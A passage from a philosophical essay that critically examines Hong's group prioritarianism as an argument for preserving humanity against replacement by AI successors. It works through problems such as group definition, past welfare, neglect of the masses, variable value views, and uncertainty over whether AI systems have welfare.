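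The rule of thumb could also divide successors into groups. Engineers might build one kind of mind with a hundred times the hedonic range of another, or run one kind a thousand times faster. These features would explain huge differences in welfare among successors, so each kind would seem to qualify as a group. Hong considers a version of his replacement argument in which the ten successors who replace each human form a new group every time. He replies that we don't really have the power to do this, because we would have to treat every group in a completely different way socially. But his rule of thumb requires a feature that explains a welfare gap, not different social treatment, and engineers can build such a feature into software.

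He also discusses a gerrymandered group of everyone with exactly as much welfare as a man called Bob. Someone might claim that being at Bob's level explains why these people's welfare differs from everyone else's. If no two people have exactly the same welfare, this way of grouping puts each person in a group of one, and the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Hong replies that we should ask whether moving welfare to people at Bob's level would be better just because they belong to that group. It obviously wouldn't, so the group is irrelevant.

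We therefore find out which groups matter by consulting our judgements about how to distribute welfare, although the theory was supposed to guide those judgements. Writing as FSH in the 2023 draft, Hong doubted that anyone could do better, because he expected every set of principles to include some irrelevant group. The published paper omits this doubt but keeps a defence based on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals.

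Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. On Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Suppose the US president had pressed a nuclear launch button during the Korean War. A world in which the button malfunctions is much more like ours overall than a world with a nuclear explosion. If overall similarity were what mattered, it would be true that the button would have malfunctioned, which seems false. Hong concludes that we have to use our judgements about counterfactuals to work out which kinds of similarity matter. Lewis's theory is still informative because it explains the logic of counterfactuals. For example, it explains how a match that would light if I struck it might not light if I soaked it and then struck it.

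The comparison with Lewis's theory shows that a theory can be useful without defining its central term independently. But Lewis's logical results hold for any kind of similarity, whereas the result Hong calls most crucial, that Beneficent Replacement is false, depends on how we divide individuals into groups. Beneficent Replacement is true if each individual is a separate group or if everyone belongs to the same group. To show that it is false, Hong must first assume that the line between humans and successors matters. If we check this assumption by asking whether it's better to move welfare from successors to humans because they are human, we are asking the question the theory was meant to answer.

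We could escape this circle by using other cases to decide what makes groups matter, and then applying the answer to humans and their successors. Someone who finds Job Offer convincing might conclude that large differences between groups matter in general. The argument for humanity would then be no stronger than the intuition about Job Offer, and it would also depend on AI systems resembling a privileged group of people in the relevant ways.

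### Whether a group can be well or badly off

Hong talks about being fair to groups, which makes most sense if things can go well or badly for a group itself. Wiland (2022) sets out four positions on group welfare in *What Is Group Well-Being?* Eliminativists think that only individuals have welfare. This is plausible for people waiting outside a Walmart, since each of them could be better off but the queue probably couldn't. On a reductive view, a group's welfare is a mathematical function of its members' welfare. On an independent view, it depends on something else entirely, as when a company does well by making a lot of widgets. Partialists think that it depends partly on members' welfare and partly on other things. Wiland suspects that different answers are right for different kinds of group.

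Hong's formula is reductive and simply adds up the members' welfare. Wiland agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that sums are implausible, because they lead to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Averages have problems too, since 99 unhappy people and one sufficiently happy person can have a higher average than 100 moderately well-off people. Wiland also thinks that a group might do badly even if all its members do well, in which case no function of their welfare would be enough to determine the group's welfare.

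Other philosophers have defended group welfare more directly, but mostly for kinds of groups that don't include humanity. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, discusses the common view that only something capable of consciousness can have welfare. He accepts for the sake of argument that groups aren't conscious, but points out that firms and charities have goals and plans. If a state counts as a desire because of the role it plays, such groups can have desires, and on theories that equate welfare with satisfied desires, they can also have welfare. His argument covers groups with an internal structure and some way of making decisions, and he takes no position on other groups. *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025), a Syracuse University dissertation, also defends the welfare of group agents.

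Humanity has no way of making decisions as a whole, as Sutton pointed out when he argued that nobody could stop AI succession. A tightly coordinated AI civilisation might meet Takahashi's conditions much better than humanity does. Takahashi's argument could therefore support the claim that the successors have group welfare without supporting the same claim about humanity.

A species may be a closer parallel than a company. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) proposes that a species' group welfare is whatever benefits its members collectively, as part of the species. This includes structures such as reproduction and social organisation, insofar as they support individual members' welfare. On this account, humanity can have group welfare without a government. But if the last humans live long and happy lives, ending reproduction removes support only from people who will never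 be born, and it is controversial whether their absence is a loss to anyone.

This dispute also affects Hong's claim to be a welfarist. In Job Offer, he can say that hiring B is better because it does more for a worse-off group, but this explanation is purely welfarist only if groups have welfare. If eliminativists are right, the group totals are just sums we have chosen to calculate, and the outcomes differ only in which group gets a member with a job. Someone could still care about that difference, but they would be valuing something in addition to welfare, like diversity, and Hong was trying to do without such values.

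### What continues the human group

Whatever happens, everyone alive today will be dead in a little over a century, and new people will have replaced them. Matthew Barnett coined the term "shumanity" for the people alive at present, as distinct from humanity across the generations. He asks whether it would be much worse for AI to end shumanity than for this ordinary turnover to do so. To treat replacement by AI as a special loss, group prioritarians need a group that survives the turnover. They then have to explain why a baby born in 2200 would belong to that group but an AI system built that year would not.

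The obvious definition of humanity, by biological descent, would exclude the emulated minds in a future that Mogensen imagines. No human bodies remain, but there are billions of these minds, which descend from scans of people's brains and have personalities and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would find this very different from human extinction. Mogensen thinks that the right definition of humanity depends on why we want it to continue. Somebody who wants to preserve humanity as a valuable thing that already exists will look for minds and bodies like today's, while somebody who mainly cares about which values guide the future could accept extremely alien descendants, provided that they became alien "for the right reasons".

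Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, go further and propose artificial heirs. Their proposal is meant for a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable epidemics, that leaves humanity time to prepare. They don't think replacing humans is desirable in itself. Humanoid robots would learn to imitate particular people, including their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections, and would take on their memories as stories, images and sounds. The inspiration is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can take the place of her seriously ill daughter. Other heirs might carry on general human knowledge and experience without copying anyone in particular.

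Lavazza and Vilaça want the heirs to lack antisocial tendencies, and suggest an algorithm could help choose which traits to pass on. They doubt anyone could build billions of heirs, so someone would also have to decide whom to copy. They think the heirs would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, and that only part of the world's value would survive with them. But they argue that even unconscious heirs could behave morally and might restart the evolution of sentient life, which would give them more value than a mere tool but less than a person.

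For a welfarist, heirs with no welfare add nothing to any group. If heirs or emulated minds did have welfare, it would matter greatly whether they counted as human. Suppose emulated minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources as biological humans do. If both belong to the human group, only their combined welfare matters, and giving all of humanity's resources to the emulated minds multiplies that total by 1,000. Group prioritarianism would then favour the end of biological humans. If emulated minds don't count as human, the theory treats them like any other successors.

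Hong's rule of thumb seems to put digital minds outside the human group, because being digital explains their much higher welfare. The rule would then also exclude a woman who uploads her mind, even if her memories, character and friendships stay the same. To protect *Homo sapiens* in particular, a group prioritarian would have to make biology a condition of membership, and would need a reason to think biology matters enough.

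### Whether creating a group can make things better

Adding up g over groups has a strange consequence, which Hong illustrates with a population whose total welfare is 1,000. The population has no relevant divisions until somebody slightly oppresses the bald people, which makes them a separate group. Their total is now just under 500, and everyone else's is 500. Because each group starts from the steep part of g, the outcome can score higher than before. With square roots, the value rises from about 32 to about 45. Even severe oppression could raise the value, since bald people's total could fall from 500 to 86 before the advantage disappeared.

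Hong calls this ridiculous. To avoid it, he adapts the person-affecting slogan and wants to favour making groups happy while staying neutral about making happy groups. Under his strong group-affecting principle, populations containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a group never makes the world better.

But creating a new group never makes the world worse either. Hong admits that forming a new group through oppression would not be worse, and finds this unsavoury. It may be harder to accept than he suggests, because the same people exist before and after the oppression, some are worse off, and nobody is better off. Even a strong person-affecting view can count that as worse. The principle also makes no exception for miserable groups, so creating a new group of suffering AI systems wouldn't make the world worse.

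FSH defended the principle with an example that the published paper leaves out. Suppose that using up resources now would lead to a new species of insect with lives worth living, while conserving them would lead to a new species of bird with better lives. On the strong principle, the birds' better lives give us no reason to conserve, and the draft accepts this. Many people may agree about birds and insects, but the principle also applies to AI systems. If we had to choose between creating two new kinds of AI system, one with wonderful lives and one with lives barely worth living, neither choice would lead to a better world than the other.

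Hong also describes a weak group-affecting principle, under which effects on groups are one consideration among several. Oppressing bald people helps no existing group and lowers total welfare, so the weak principle allows us to call it worse overall. Hong still leans towards the strong principle.

### Humans alone, coexistence and replacement

A world that only ever contained successors could not be compared with one that contained only humans. Hong argues that this doesn't matter in practice, because humans already exist and nobody can now bring about a world that never had any. The available futures are one with humans only, one in which humans and successors coexist, and one in which humans die out and successors take their place. The human group exists at some point in all three, and the successor group exists only in the last two, so those two can be compared with each other.

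| Comparison | Strong principle | Weak principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only and coexistence | Incomparable | Depends on how much each consideration counts |
| Humans only and replacement | Incomparable | Worse for humanity, but total welfare is much higher |
| Coexistence and replacement | Coexistence is better, if the resources are divided well | Worse for humanity, but total welfare is higher |

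Hong gives an analogy with individuals. Suppose worlds with different people in them are incomparable. Then we can't compare a world where only Alice exists with one where Alice and Bob both live. But we can compare that second world with one where somebody kills Alice to produce Bob, because both people exist at some time in each.

For this to work, a group must count as part of a world even if it has died out. This fits Reparations, where a group's past welfare affects how much priority it has now. But if we apply g to the whole of a group's history, the loss from replacement gets smaller. Suppose 100 billion humans have lived so far and future resources could support another 500 trillion, which is Sagan's estimate. If past and future lives are equally good, then with square roots and k = 1,000, humans should get about 0.08% of future resources instead of 0.1%. If there were room for fewer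 than 100 trillion more human lives, group prioritarianism would favour complete replacement, because past lives would already have brought humanity's total above its best level.

With the logarithm, the infinite penalty for extinction disappears, because the welfare of past humans keeps humanity's total above zero. On the same figures, avoiding replacement would be worth giving up about 97% of future resources. This is still a great deal, but perhaps more sensible than the infinite penalty, which would justify giving up any share short of everything.

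Group prioritarianism has a more serious limit when coexistence isn't possible. Suppose a government can either build successors or leave humans on their own, and it knows that any successors it builds will take all the resources and humans will die out. On the strong principle, neither future is better, so group prioritarianism provides no objection to building them. If coexistence became possible, replacement would be worse than one of the available futures, even though the same thing would happen to humanity. Hong concludes that humanity should not be replaced "when the supers come". That conclusion applies once successors exist, but many people would want a defence of humanity to include a reason not to create successors who will replace us.

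### How neutral additions cancel losses

Suppose that humanity died out and nothing replaced it. This future contains the same groups as a future with only humans, so the strong principle allows us to compare the two, and extinction is clearly worse. Adding a large population of happy successors to the extinction future is supposed to be neutral, but it makes that future incomparable with the humans-only future rather than worse than it.

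This is the "greedy" neutrality that John Broome found in views about creating happy people. As Mogensen explains, anyone who is neutral about extra happy lives has to reject what Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. On this principle, an outcome that differs from another in just two ways, one bad and one neutral, is worse overall. Broome finds the principle compelling and rejects neutrality. Several philosophers, including Frick, prefer to keep neutrality and give up the principle.

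Neutral additions can cancel gains too. In another of Mogensen's examples, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. We then raise her welfare to 6 and add Beom-seok, with a welfare of 1, which seems to combine an improvement with a neutral change. An outcome in which they have 5 each would be better than this one, since it is more equal and has a higher total welfare. But that equal outcome differs from the original only by the addition of Beom-seok, which is neutral, so it can't be better than the original. The outcome in which Afryea gained therefore can't be better than the original either.

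For groups, this means that coexistence is never better than a future with only humans, however much humans gain from coexisting. Suppose that successors cured every human disease, doubled human welfare and enjoyed their own lives. Every human would be better off, but the strong principle implies that the outcome would not be better. Hong wants to deny that we have any reason to create successors, but it is hard to believe that a large benefit to humans would count for nothing. Mogensen similarly warns that if people are neutral about happy lives but want humanity to survive for some other reason, the neutral lives might cancel that reason too.

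Frick later suggested that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which outcomes are available. On this revised view, Afryea alone at 5 is better than Afryea and Beom-seok at 4 each, at least when those are the only options, because everyone in the second outcome is worse off than everyone in the first. Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and that it would be odd if their ranking changed just because someone had a choice. Frick's explanation wouldn't count in favor of keeping humanity anyway, because the successors are better off than the humans they replace.

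The weak principle avoids these problems by letting us compare all worlds. Hong rejects it because the successors' enormous welfare might outweigh the loss of humanity, and writes that he prefers the strong principle "in the interests of humanity". Humanity's interests give us a reason to hope that the strong principle is true, but they are little evidence that it is.

How easily the gains from replacement outweigh the loss of humanity depends on the alternative. Suppose humans would produce 100 units of welfare with all the resources, and successors would produce 100,000. Compared with the best division under square roots, where humans keep 0.1% of the resources, replacement adds only about 100 units. A weak group-affecting view could condemn replacement in this case by treating the end of humanity as slightly worse than losing all the welfare humans could ever have produced. Compared with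 an equal split, replacement adds almost 50,000 units. Compared with a future of humans alone, it adds 99,900, so to condemn replacement, the view would have to treat the end of humanity as about a thousand times as bad as losing all that human welfare.

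## Difficult verdicts of the group view

Even if everyone agreed on which groups matter, group prioritarianism would have some strange consequences. The value of helping someone would depend on how happy people were thousands of years ago, and a favour to royalty could matter more than help for an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Hong accepts some of these consequences and suggests repairs for others. (The calculations from here to the end of the section are own working, except where credited to someone else.)

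### Egyptology

A well-known objection to the average view is that it makes the value of a new life depend on how well off people were in the distant past. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily. On the average view, the child makes the world better only if its welfare is above the average of everyone else who ever lives. The couple would therefore have to consider how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and its Egyptian version to Derek Parfit in 1984.

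Supporters of the average view can't easily leave the dead out of the average. Parfit (1984) thinks the view should cover everyone who ever lives. The view then implies that a history in which Adam and Eve were very happy and had no children would be better than one in which millions of people had lives almost as good.

Group prioritarianism also makes ancient history relevant. Hong imagines a world of Egyptians and non-Egyptians, with one chocolate bar to give to either Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who isn't. The two are equally well off. If a golden age in ancient Egypt raised the Egyptians' total wellbeing above that of the other group, the view implies that Brandon should get the chocolate.

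Hong thinks this is less bad than the problem for the average view. Giving the chocolate to either man would make the world better, and Hong's theory doesn't imply that a group's continued existence makes things worse. He also calls sensitivity to history "a feature and not a bug". An oppressed group's claim to reparations shouldn't disappear when its members become as well off as their former oppressors, but on ordinary prioritarianism it may.

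Tarsney and colleagues offer a way to test this reply. They accept that other people's welfare can sometimes affect the value of a new life, since someone who cares about equality within communities may ask how well off the child's neighbours would be. They find such an effect implausible only when the other people have no morally significant relationship to the child. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a baby had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of the ancient Egyptians, even though she lived at the same time as some of them.

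By this standard, Hong's reply works for reparations, because one group wronged the other. It doesn't work for the chocolate bar, since nothing in the example suggests that Egypt's golden age came at anyone's expense. Hong could try to count history only where such a relationship exists. But as Tarsney and colleagues point out, these relationships don't sort people into separate groups, which Hong's formula needs. A chain of them could connect a woman in Cairo today to an ancient Egyptian even if the two had no such relationship with each other.

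### How past welfare counts against future humans

As noted earlier, counting past welfare shrinks the share of resources that humans should get once successors arrive, sometimes to nothing. To see when that happens, let W be the welfare of all humans up to that point, and R the welfare that humans would get if they used all the remaining resources. If humans get a fraction s of those resources, their group's total is W + sR and the successors' total is kR(1 − s). With square roots, the value of the outcome is

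O = √(W + sR) + √(kR(1 − s))

The best share for humans, found as before by making the two groups' marginal gains equal, is

s = (R − kW) / (R(1 + k))

If W is 0, the best share is 1/(1 + k), the same 0.1% as before. The share shrinks as W grows. Once W reaches R/k, the share is zero and full replacement is best on this view. With the logarithm, the best share is (R − W)/(2R), which reaches zero when W equals R. With γ = 2, it reaches zero only when W is about 32 times R.

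How much this matters depends on how long humanity could last. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of 100 years each. As before, the table assumes 100 billion past lives, equally good past and future lives, and a k of 1,000. The first three rows also assume that ten billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 100 years.

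| Humans' possible future | Further human lives | Best share, g = √w | Best share, g = ln(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years on Earth | 100 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 years on Earth | 1 trillion | 0% | 45% |
| 1 million years on Earth | 100 trillion | 0% | 49.95% |
| Settling the stars | 10³² | 0.1% | 50% |

If humans could settle the stars, their past would hardly matter. But if they could expect no more than a million years on Earth, a group prioritarian who used square roots would want successors to have everything. Past lives were probably worse than the table assumes. If they had on average only a tenth of the assumed welfare, the threshold would fall from a million years to 100,000.

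The group view also oddly implies that the happier past humans were, the weaker the case for future ones. Evidence that prehistoric people had wonderful lives would then be a reason to end humanity sooner. Hong can still say that an extra happy human never makes the world worse if that human takes no resources from others. But humans use resources that successors could use, so keeping humanity going can be the worse choice.

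Hong's formula leaves out W because it counts only what each group gets from the resources being divided. This is hard to defend given his treatment of reparations, where the oppressed group has priority only because of the past. If a low past total strengthens a group's claim, a high past total should weaken it.

His comparison of coexistence with replacement also gives a reason to count past humans' welfare, because it depends on treating humanity as part of a world in which humans have died out. If past humans are enough to make humanity part of that world, it is hard to see why their welfare wouldn't be part of humanity's total.

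He could stipulate that only present and future welfare counts. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* considers a similar restriction for other theories, and objects that the restriction gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead people who share the same theory and the same facts to disagree about what to do if they act at different times. Suppose that group A will get 100 units of welfare today regardless, and that somebody will divide another 100 between A and B tomorrow. If we use square roots, a person planning today wants B to get all of tomorrow's welfare, which would leave the groups equal. A person who decides tomorrow and ignores the welfare A has already received will split the second 100 evenly.

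Hong might instead count past injustice and ignore past welfare. This would fit the intuition about reparations better and stop a happy past from counting against humanity. But he would then be valuing justice as well as welfare, and he was trying to defend humanity without doing that.

### Neglect the Masses

Hong finds another case much more worrying. The Few are a handful of fabulously well-off royals, and the Masses are an astronomically large population with lives barely worth living. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal, whose life would be just okay. If the Masses are numerous enough, their combined welfare exceeds that of the Few, which makes the royals the worse-off group. Hong concludes that if g is concave enough, his theory favours creating the royal.

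Suppose ten royals have a welfare of 1,000 each, for a total of 10,000, and a trillion people have a welfare of 0.01 each, for a total of ten billion. The new royal would have a welfare of 50.

| Priority function | Value added by doubling the Masses' welfare | Value added by the new royal |
|---|---|---|
| g = √w | 41,421 | 0.25 |
| g = ln(w) | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| g = −1/w (γ = 2) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

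With the two functions that Hong uses, helping the Masses adds far more value than adding the new royal. His verdict follows with γ = 2, where the new royal adds about 10,000 times as much value as helping the Masses. More generally, γ must be above 1 for doubling a group's welfare to add less value when the group's total is larger. Humans would also get more than half of all resources in a division with one group of successors at these values of γ. So anyone who chooses such a γ to protect humanity will sometimes have to neglect the Masses.

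A weaker version of the problem arises even with square roots. One extra unit of welfare for a royal then counts for as much as 1,000 extra units spread across the Masses. The view began as a way to help disadvantaged groups, but it can favour royals because there are so few of them.

### Variable value views

Hong considers changing how we measure a group's welfare. On variable value views, which Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, introduced, adding people matters more when the population is small. In a simple version, the value of a population is

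average welfare × h(number of people)

where h always increases but never exceeds some upper limit. In a small population, h can be nearly proportional to the number of people, so the view behaves like the total view. In a very large one, h is almost constant and the view behaves like the average view.

A variable value view can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if there is a limit to the total value that extra lives can add. Even if each life adds less than the one before, the total may have no limit. Parfit gives the example of lives that add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never reaches 2.

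Suppose h(n) = 1000n/(1000 + n), which approaches 1,000 as n grows. The Masses' group welfare is now just under 10, and the royals' is about 9,901, so the Masses are the worse-off group. With γ = 2, doubling their welfare adds more than 100,000 times as much value as creating the royal.

Hong suggests that Hurka's view may fit most naturally within group prioritarianism. Hurka opens his article with Thomas Aquinas's remark that even though an angel is better than a stone, two angels aren't necessarily better than an angel and a stone. But a variable value view can't protect humanity if it treats everyone as one population. Once there are enough happy successors, adding a human adds almost no value by increasing the population and lowers the average, so it would be better not to add that human even if this required no sacrifice. Measuring each group separately avoids this.

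Averaging within each group, however, causes trouble again. If humanity's future is long and splendid, a happy professor living today could have lower welfare than most people who will ever live. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, expect most readers to think that the professor's existence would still not make the world worse. In such a huge population, a variable value view can imply this only if it moves away from the total view very slowly as numbers grow. But such a view also ranks many enormous populations with barely good lives above smaller populations with excellent lives. It therefore implies a great many instances of the Repugnant Conclusion, though not the universal claim. Spears and Stefánsson don't think a theory has to avoid that conclusion, but people who adopt variable value views usually do.

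Hong faces the same choice within each group. If h levels off quickly, happy humans with below-average lives can lower humanity's group welfare, and he can no longer claim that prolonging a group's existence never makes things worse. If h levels off slowly, a large enough population with barely good lives can again count as the better-off group.

Counting past humans makes this problem worse. Suppose h reaches half its limit at ten billion people. The 100 billion humans who have already lived then bring it to 91% of the limit, so even an endless future of equally good human lives could raise humanity's group welfare by only another tenth. Hong could apply the limit to each generation separately and add the results. But Tarsney and colleagues show that a similar view, which adds up the average welfare of each generation, implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough generations of barely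 good lives can outweigh any excellent population.

### The Few and the Masses at once

Hong's alternative is to accept the result and neglect the Masses. Compared with insects, he says, humans are the Few. A theory that always favoured the Masses might require us to spend all human resources on insects, or on swarms of AI systems with even less welfare than an insect. But a theory that always favoured the Few would be bad for humans too, because super-beneficiaries would be the Few compared with us. He considers group prioritarianism a reasonable middle ground.

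Whether the group view gives humans priority over insects depends on whether insects have good lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* mentions quintillions of insects and other animals. A quintillion insects with only a millionth of a unit of welfare each would have a trillion units in total, while eight billion people at 50 have 400 billion. On these figures, humans are the worse-off group and get priority. But according to the same paper, small animals probably have slightly negative welfare on average, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. If so, the insects' total is far below zero. The square root and the logarithm aren't defined for negative totals, and any concave g that is defined for them is steeper there than it is for humans, so insects would get priority over us on a huge scale.

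The group view also has a problem when the first successor comes into existence, because its group then has just one member. Suppose that successor has a welfare of 8,000 and humanity has a total of 400 billion. If we value each group by the square root of its total welfare, one more unit for the successor counts about 7,000 times as much as one more unit for a human. The theory therefore gives priority to the group that threatens to replace us until that group's total overtakes humanity's.

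Hong admits that the results can be unintuitive, but writes that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". This gives someone who already wants humanity to survive a reason to put up with the theory, but it is not evidence that helping royalty instead of the Masses would make the world better.

### Better-off members of worse-off groups

Group prioritarianism can also favour the better-off of two individuals. Suppose Ana has a welfare of 90 and is in a group with a total of 10,000, while Ben has a welfare of 5 and is in a group with a total of 1,000,000. If we take the square root of each group's total, extra welfare in Ana's group counts ten times as much as in Ben's, so giving Ana one unit is better than giving Ben nine. Ana's group needn't contain anyone who is badly off, since about 110 people at 90 each would have that total.

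Hong acknowledges such cases but thinks we have to accept them, because otherwise a large number of successors with slightly less welfare than the average human could take priority over all human needs. An ordinary prioritarian would ask what is wrong with that, since the usual reason for priority applies to a successor whose life is going worse than a human's.

That reason was about how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Ben's life is going badly, but nobody's life has a welfare of 10,000 or 1,000,000. Giving Ana priority because of her group's total therefore seems more like a different idea that uses the same function than an extension of the prioritarian idea.

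Tarsney and colleagues make a related complaint about the view that adds up each generation's average welfare, which the philosopher Kalle Grill has defended. In their example, one generation has two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31, and the next has one person at 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose that the person at 21 is born in the second generation instead, and that everyone loses one unit. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. On this view, the change is an improvement even though it is worse for everyone. They take this to show that the view makes generations, rather than people, the basic objects of moral concern.

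Hong uses totals instead of averages, but his theory has the same problem if people can change groups. Suppose that four people have a welfare of 50 each, and that three are in one group and the fourth is in another. If we add the square roots of the groups' totals, the outcome is worth 19.3. If one of the three moves to the smaller group and everyone loses a unit of welfare, each group has a total of 98, and the outcome is worth 19.8. The value rises even though all four people are worse off. Hong's group-affecting principle doesn't prevent this, because both groups exist before and after the change.

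The best defence uses the prioritarian sum that FSH favoured in the 2023 draft, applying one concave function to each member's welfare and another to the group's sum. Worse-off members would then always get priority within their group, while an individual's own welfare and the group's sum would both matter in comparisons between groups.

Suppose the groups' sums still give a unit of welfare for Ana ten times the weight of a unit for Ben. If the function for individuals is the square root, Ben's lower welfare gives a unit for him about 4.2 times the weight of a unit for Ana. Combining the two, a unit for Ana is worth about 2.4 times as much as a unit for Ben, instead of ten times. If Ben's welfare were below 0.9, he would get priority despite his group. This seems an improvement, because severe individual need can override membership of a better-off group.

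A defender of the group view can add that fairness to groups is a separate reason, one that doesn't depend on how bad anyone's life is, and that separate reasons sometimes conflict. Someone who cares about both individuals and groups should expect cases like Ana's, just as someone who cares about both liberty and equality expects them to conflict sometimes. But this answer will persuade only people who think that a group can be badly off in a way that matters in itself.

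The seemingly simpler option of adding a term for groups to ordinary prioritarianism, multiplied by some weight λ, would protect humanity very little. With square roots, and ten successors at 8,000 able to replace each human at 80, the best number of humans in a very large universe is about (λ/198)², however large the universe is. If λ is 1, that is less than one person. To keep ten billion humans, λ would have to be about 20 million, and group totals would then outweigh individual need in most ordinary cases too. FSH's version avoids this because the group's sum affects how much every member's welfare counts.

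FSH's version still implies that the change that harms all four people is an improvement. A defender could reply that this can't happen between humans and successors, because nobody can move from one group to the other. That may be true now, but it might not be if minds could move between brains and computers. With plain totals and the best square-root division, a unit of human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as a unit of successor welfare. Leaving aside any extra resources the human needed, a successor at 8,000 becoming a human at 80 would be an improvement according to the theory, even though the only individual affected would lose 99% of its welfare.

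## If it is uncertain whether the successors have welfare

Every calculation so far has taken it for granted that the successors' lives go well. Hong does the same, but he admits in a footnote that nobody knows whether AI systems can have welfare at all, and that a full account of how to divide resources would have to allow for this. If they can't be super-beneficiaries, he adds, it becomes much easier to justify humanity's survival. Anyone who really had to decide about replacement would have to work with some probability, p, that the successors have the excellent lives they appear to have. (The calculations in this section are own working, except where credited to someone else.)

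### Desires without feelings

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems may already have welfare. Their main examples, which date from 2023, are language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in software for storing memories and making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent has a text file that records its observations, goals and plans. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

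According to many theories of desire, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, or having an internal representation that drives such behaviour. The agent's stored goal seems to count as a desire on either account. According to perhaps the most popular theory of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. Together, these theories imply that a successful party was good for the agent.

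Hedonists, who think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, have less reason to agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that language agents probably don't have pleasure if it is a distinctive kind of feeling. But they think a small change to the software might be enough to give the agents pleasure if it instead consists in wanting the experience one is having.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to the objection that nothing can be good or bad for something with no experiences. They imagine a creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. According to the objection, it has no welfare, however many of its desires are satisfied. If it gained a single unchanging experience of a blank white visual field, it would be conscious and the objection would no longer apply, but it is hard to see how that experience could make its satisfied desires start to matter.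 Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, also thinks that if satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, some beings with no capacity for consciousness have welfare.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler's commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's artificial heirs, suggests a different test. Erler asks whether you would want to live much longer if you spent the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of what you were doing. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly, or finish a novel that no one would ever consciously read. He thinks few of us would want those years. He also imagines a world containing only unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each making unprecedented advances in some branch of science or culture, and he doubts that such a world would contain much value.

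Erler grants that a person might survive as an unconscious AI system, if survival requires only continuity of memories, beliefs and desires, and these can exist without consciousness. Humanity could then go extinct while its members lived on. But he finds these assumptions unpersuasive, and the sleepwalker case suggests that such survival would be worth very little.

The examples of the white visual field and the sleepwalker suggest opposite conclusions, but they can be reconciled. Perhaps knowledge and achievement are good only when somebody experiences them. In that case, seeing an unrelated patch of white would add nothing, and neither would sleepwalking through a career. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a sleeping person's life can improve when their desires come true overnight, but unlike unconscious successors, the sleeper eventually wakes up.

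Other sceptics deny that a language agent wants anything in the first place. When a novelist works out what a character would do, the character seems to have desires too, and nobody thinks that novels contain welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer is that something has desires only if we can explain what it does without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about what it is doing. This rules out fictional characters and puppets. They think it also rules out Microsoft, because whoever files a lawsuit for the company has thoughts about what the company is doing. (By the same test, humanity as a group would have no desires to satisfy, which is awkward for anyone who wants both the successors and humanity as a whole to have welfare.)

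But the language model inside a Smallville agent looks a lot like the novelist, since it works out what somebody with a given backstory would do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which would make it part of the agent. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the same model can produce a different character's behaviour a moment later, which a cortex can't normally do.

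Some sceptics go further and think that consciousness depends on living tissue, not on computation. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. If they are right, even a perfect simulation of a human brain would feel nothing.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent thought it 90% likely that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and 65% likely that one would exist by 2100. Most doubted that a computer could have welfare without experience. Most also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would account for much of the total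 within ten years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

The probability p that a particular population of successors has wonderful lives must be lower than these figures, and it depends on how replacement happens. Erler thinks that a rogue AI built purely as a tool would be unlikely to have the qualities we'd hope for in a successor. p would be higher if designers set out to create happy minds. Still, only a very confident sceptic would put p below 1%.

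### Comparing a human with a machine

Even if the successors have welfare, we still have to compare it with ours. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, start with animals. They suppose that an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be is then at −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. These ranges are hard to find because nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much information the animal's brain processes.

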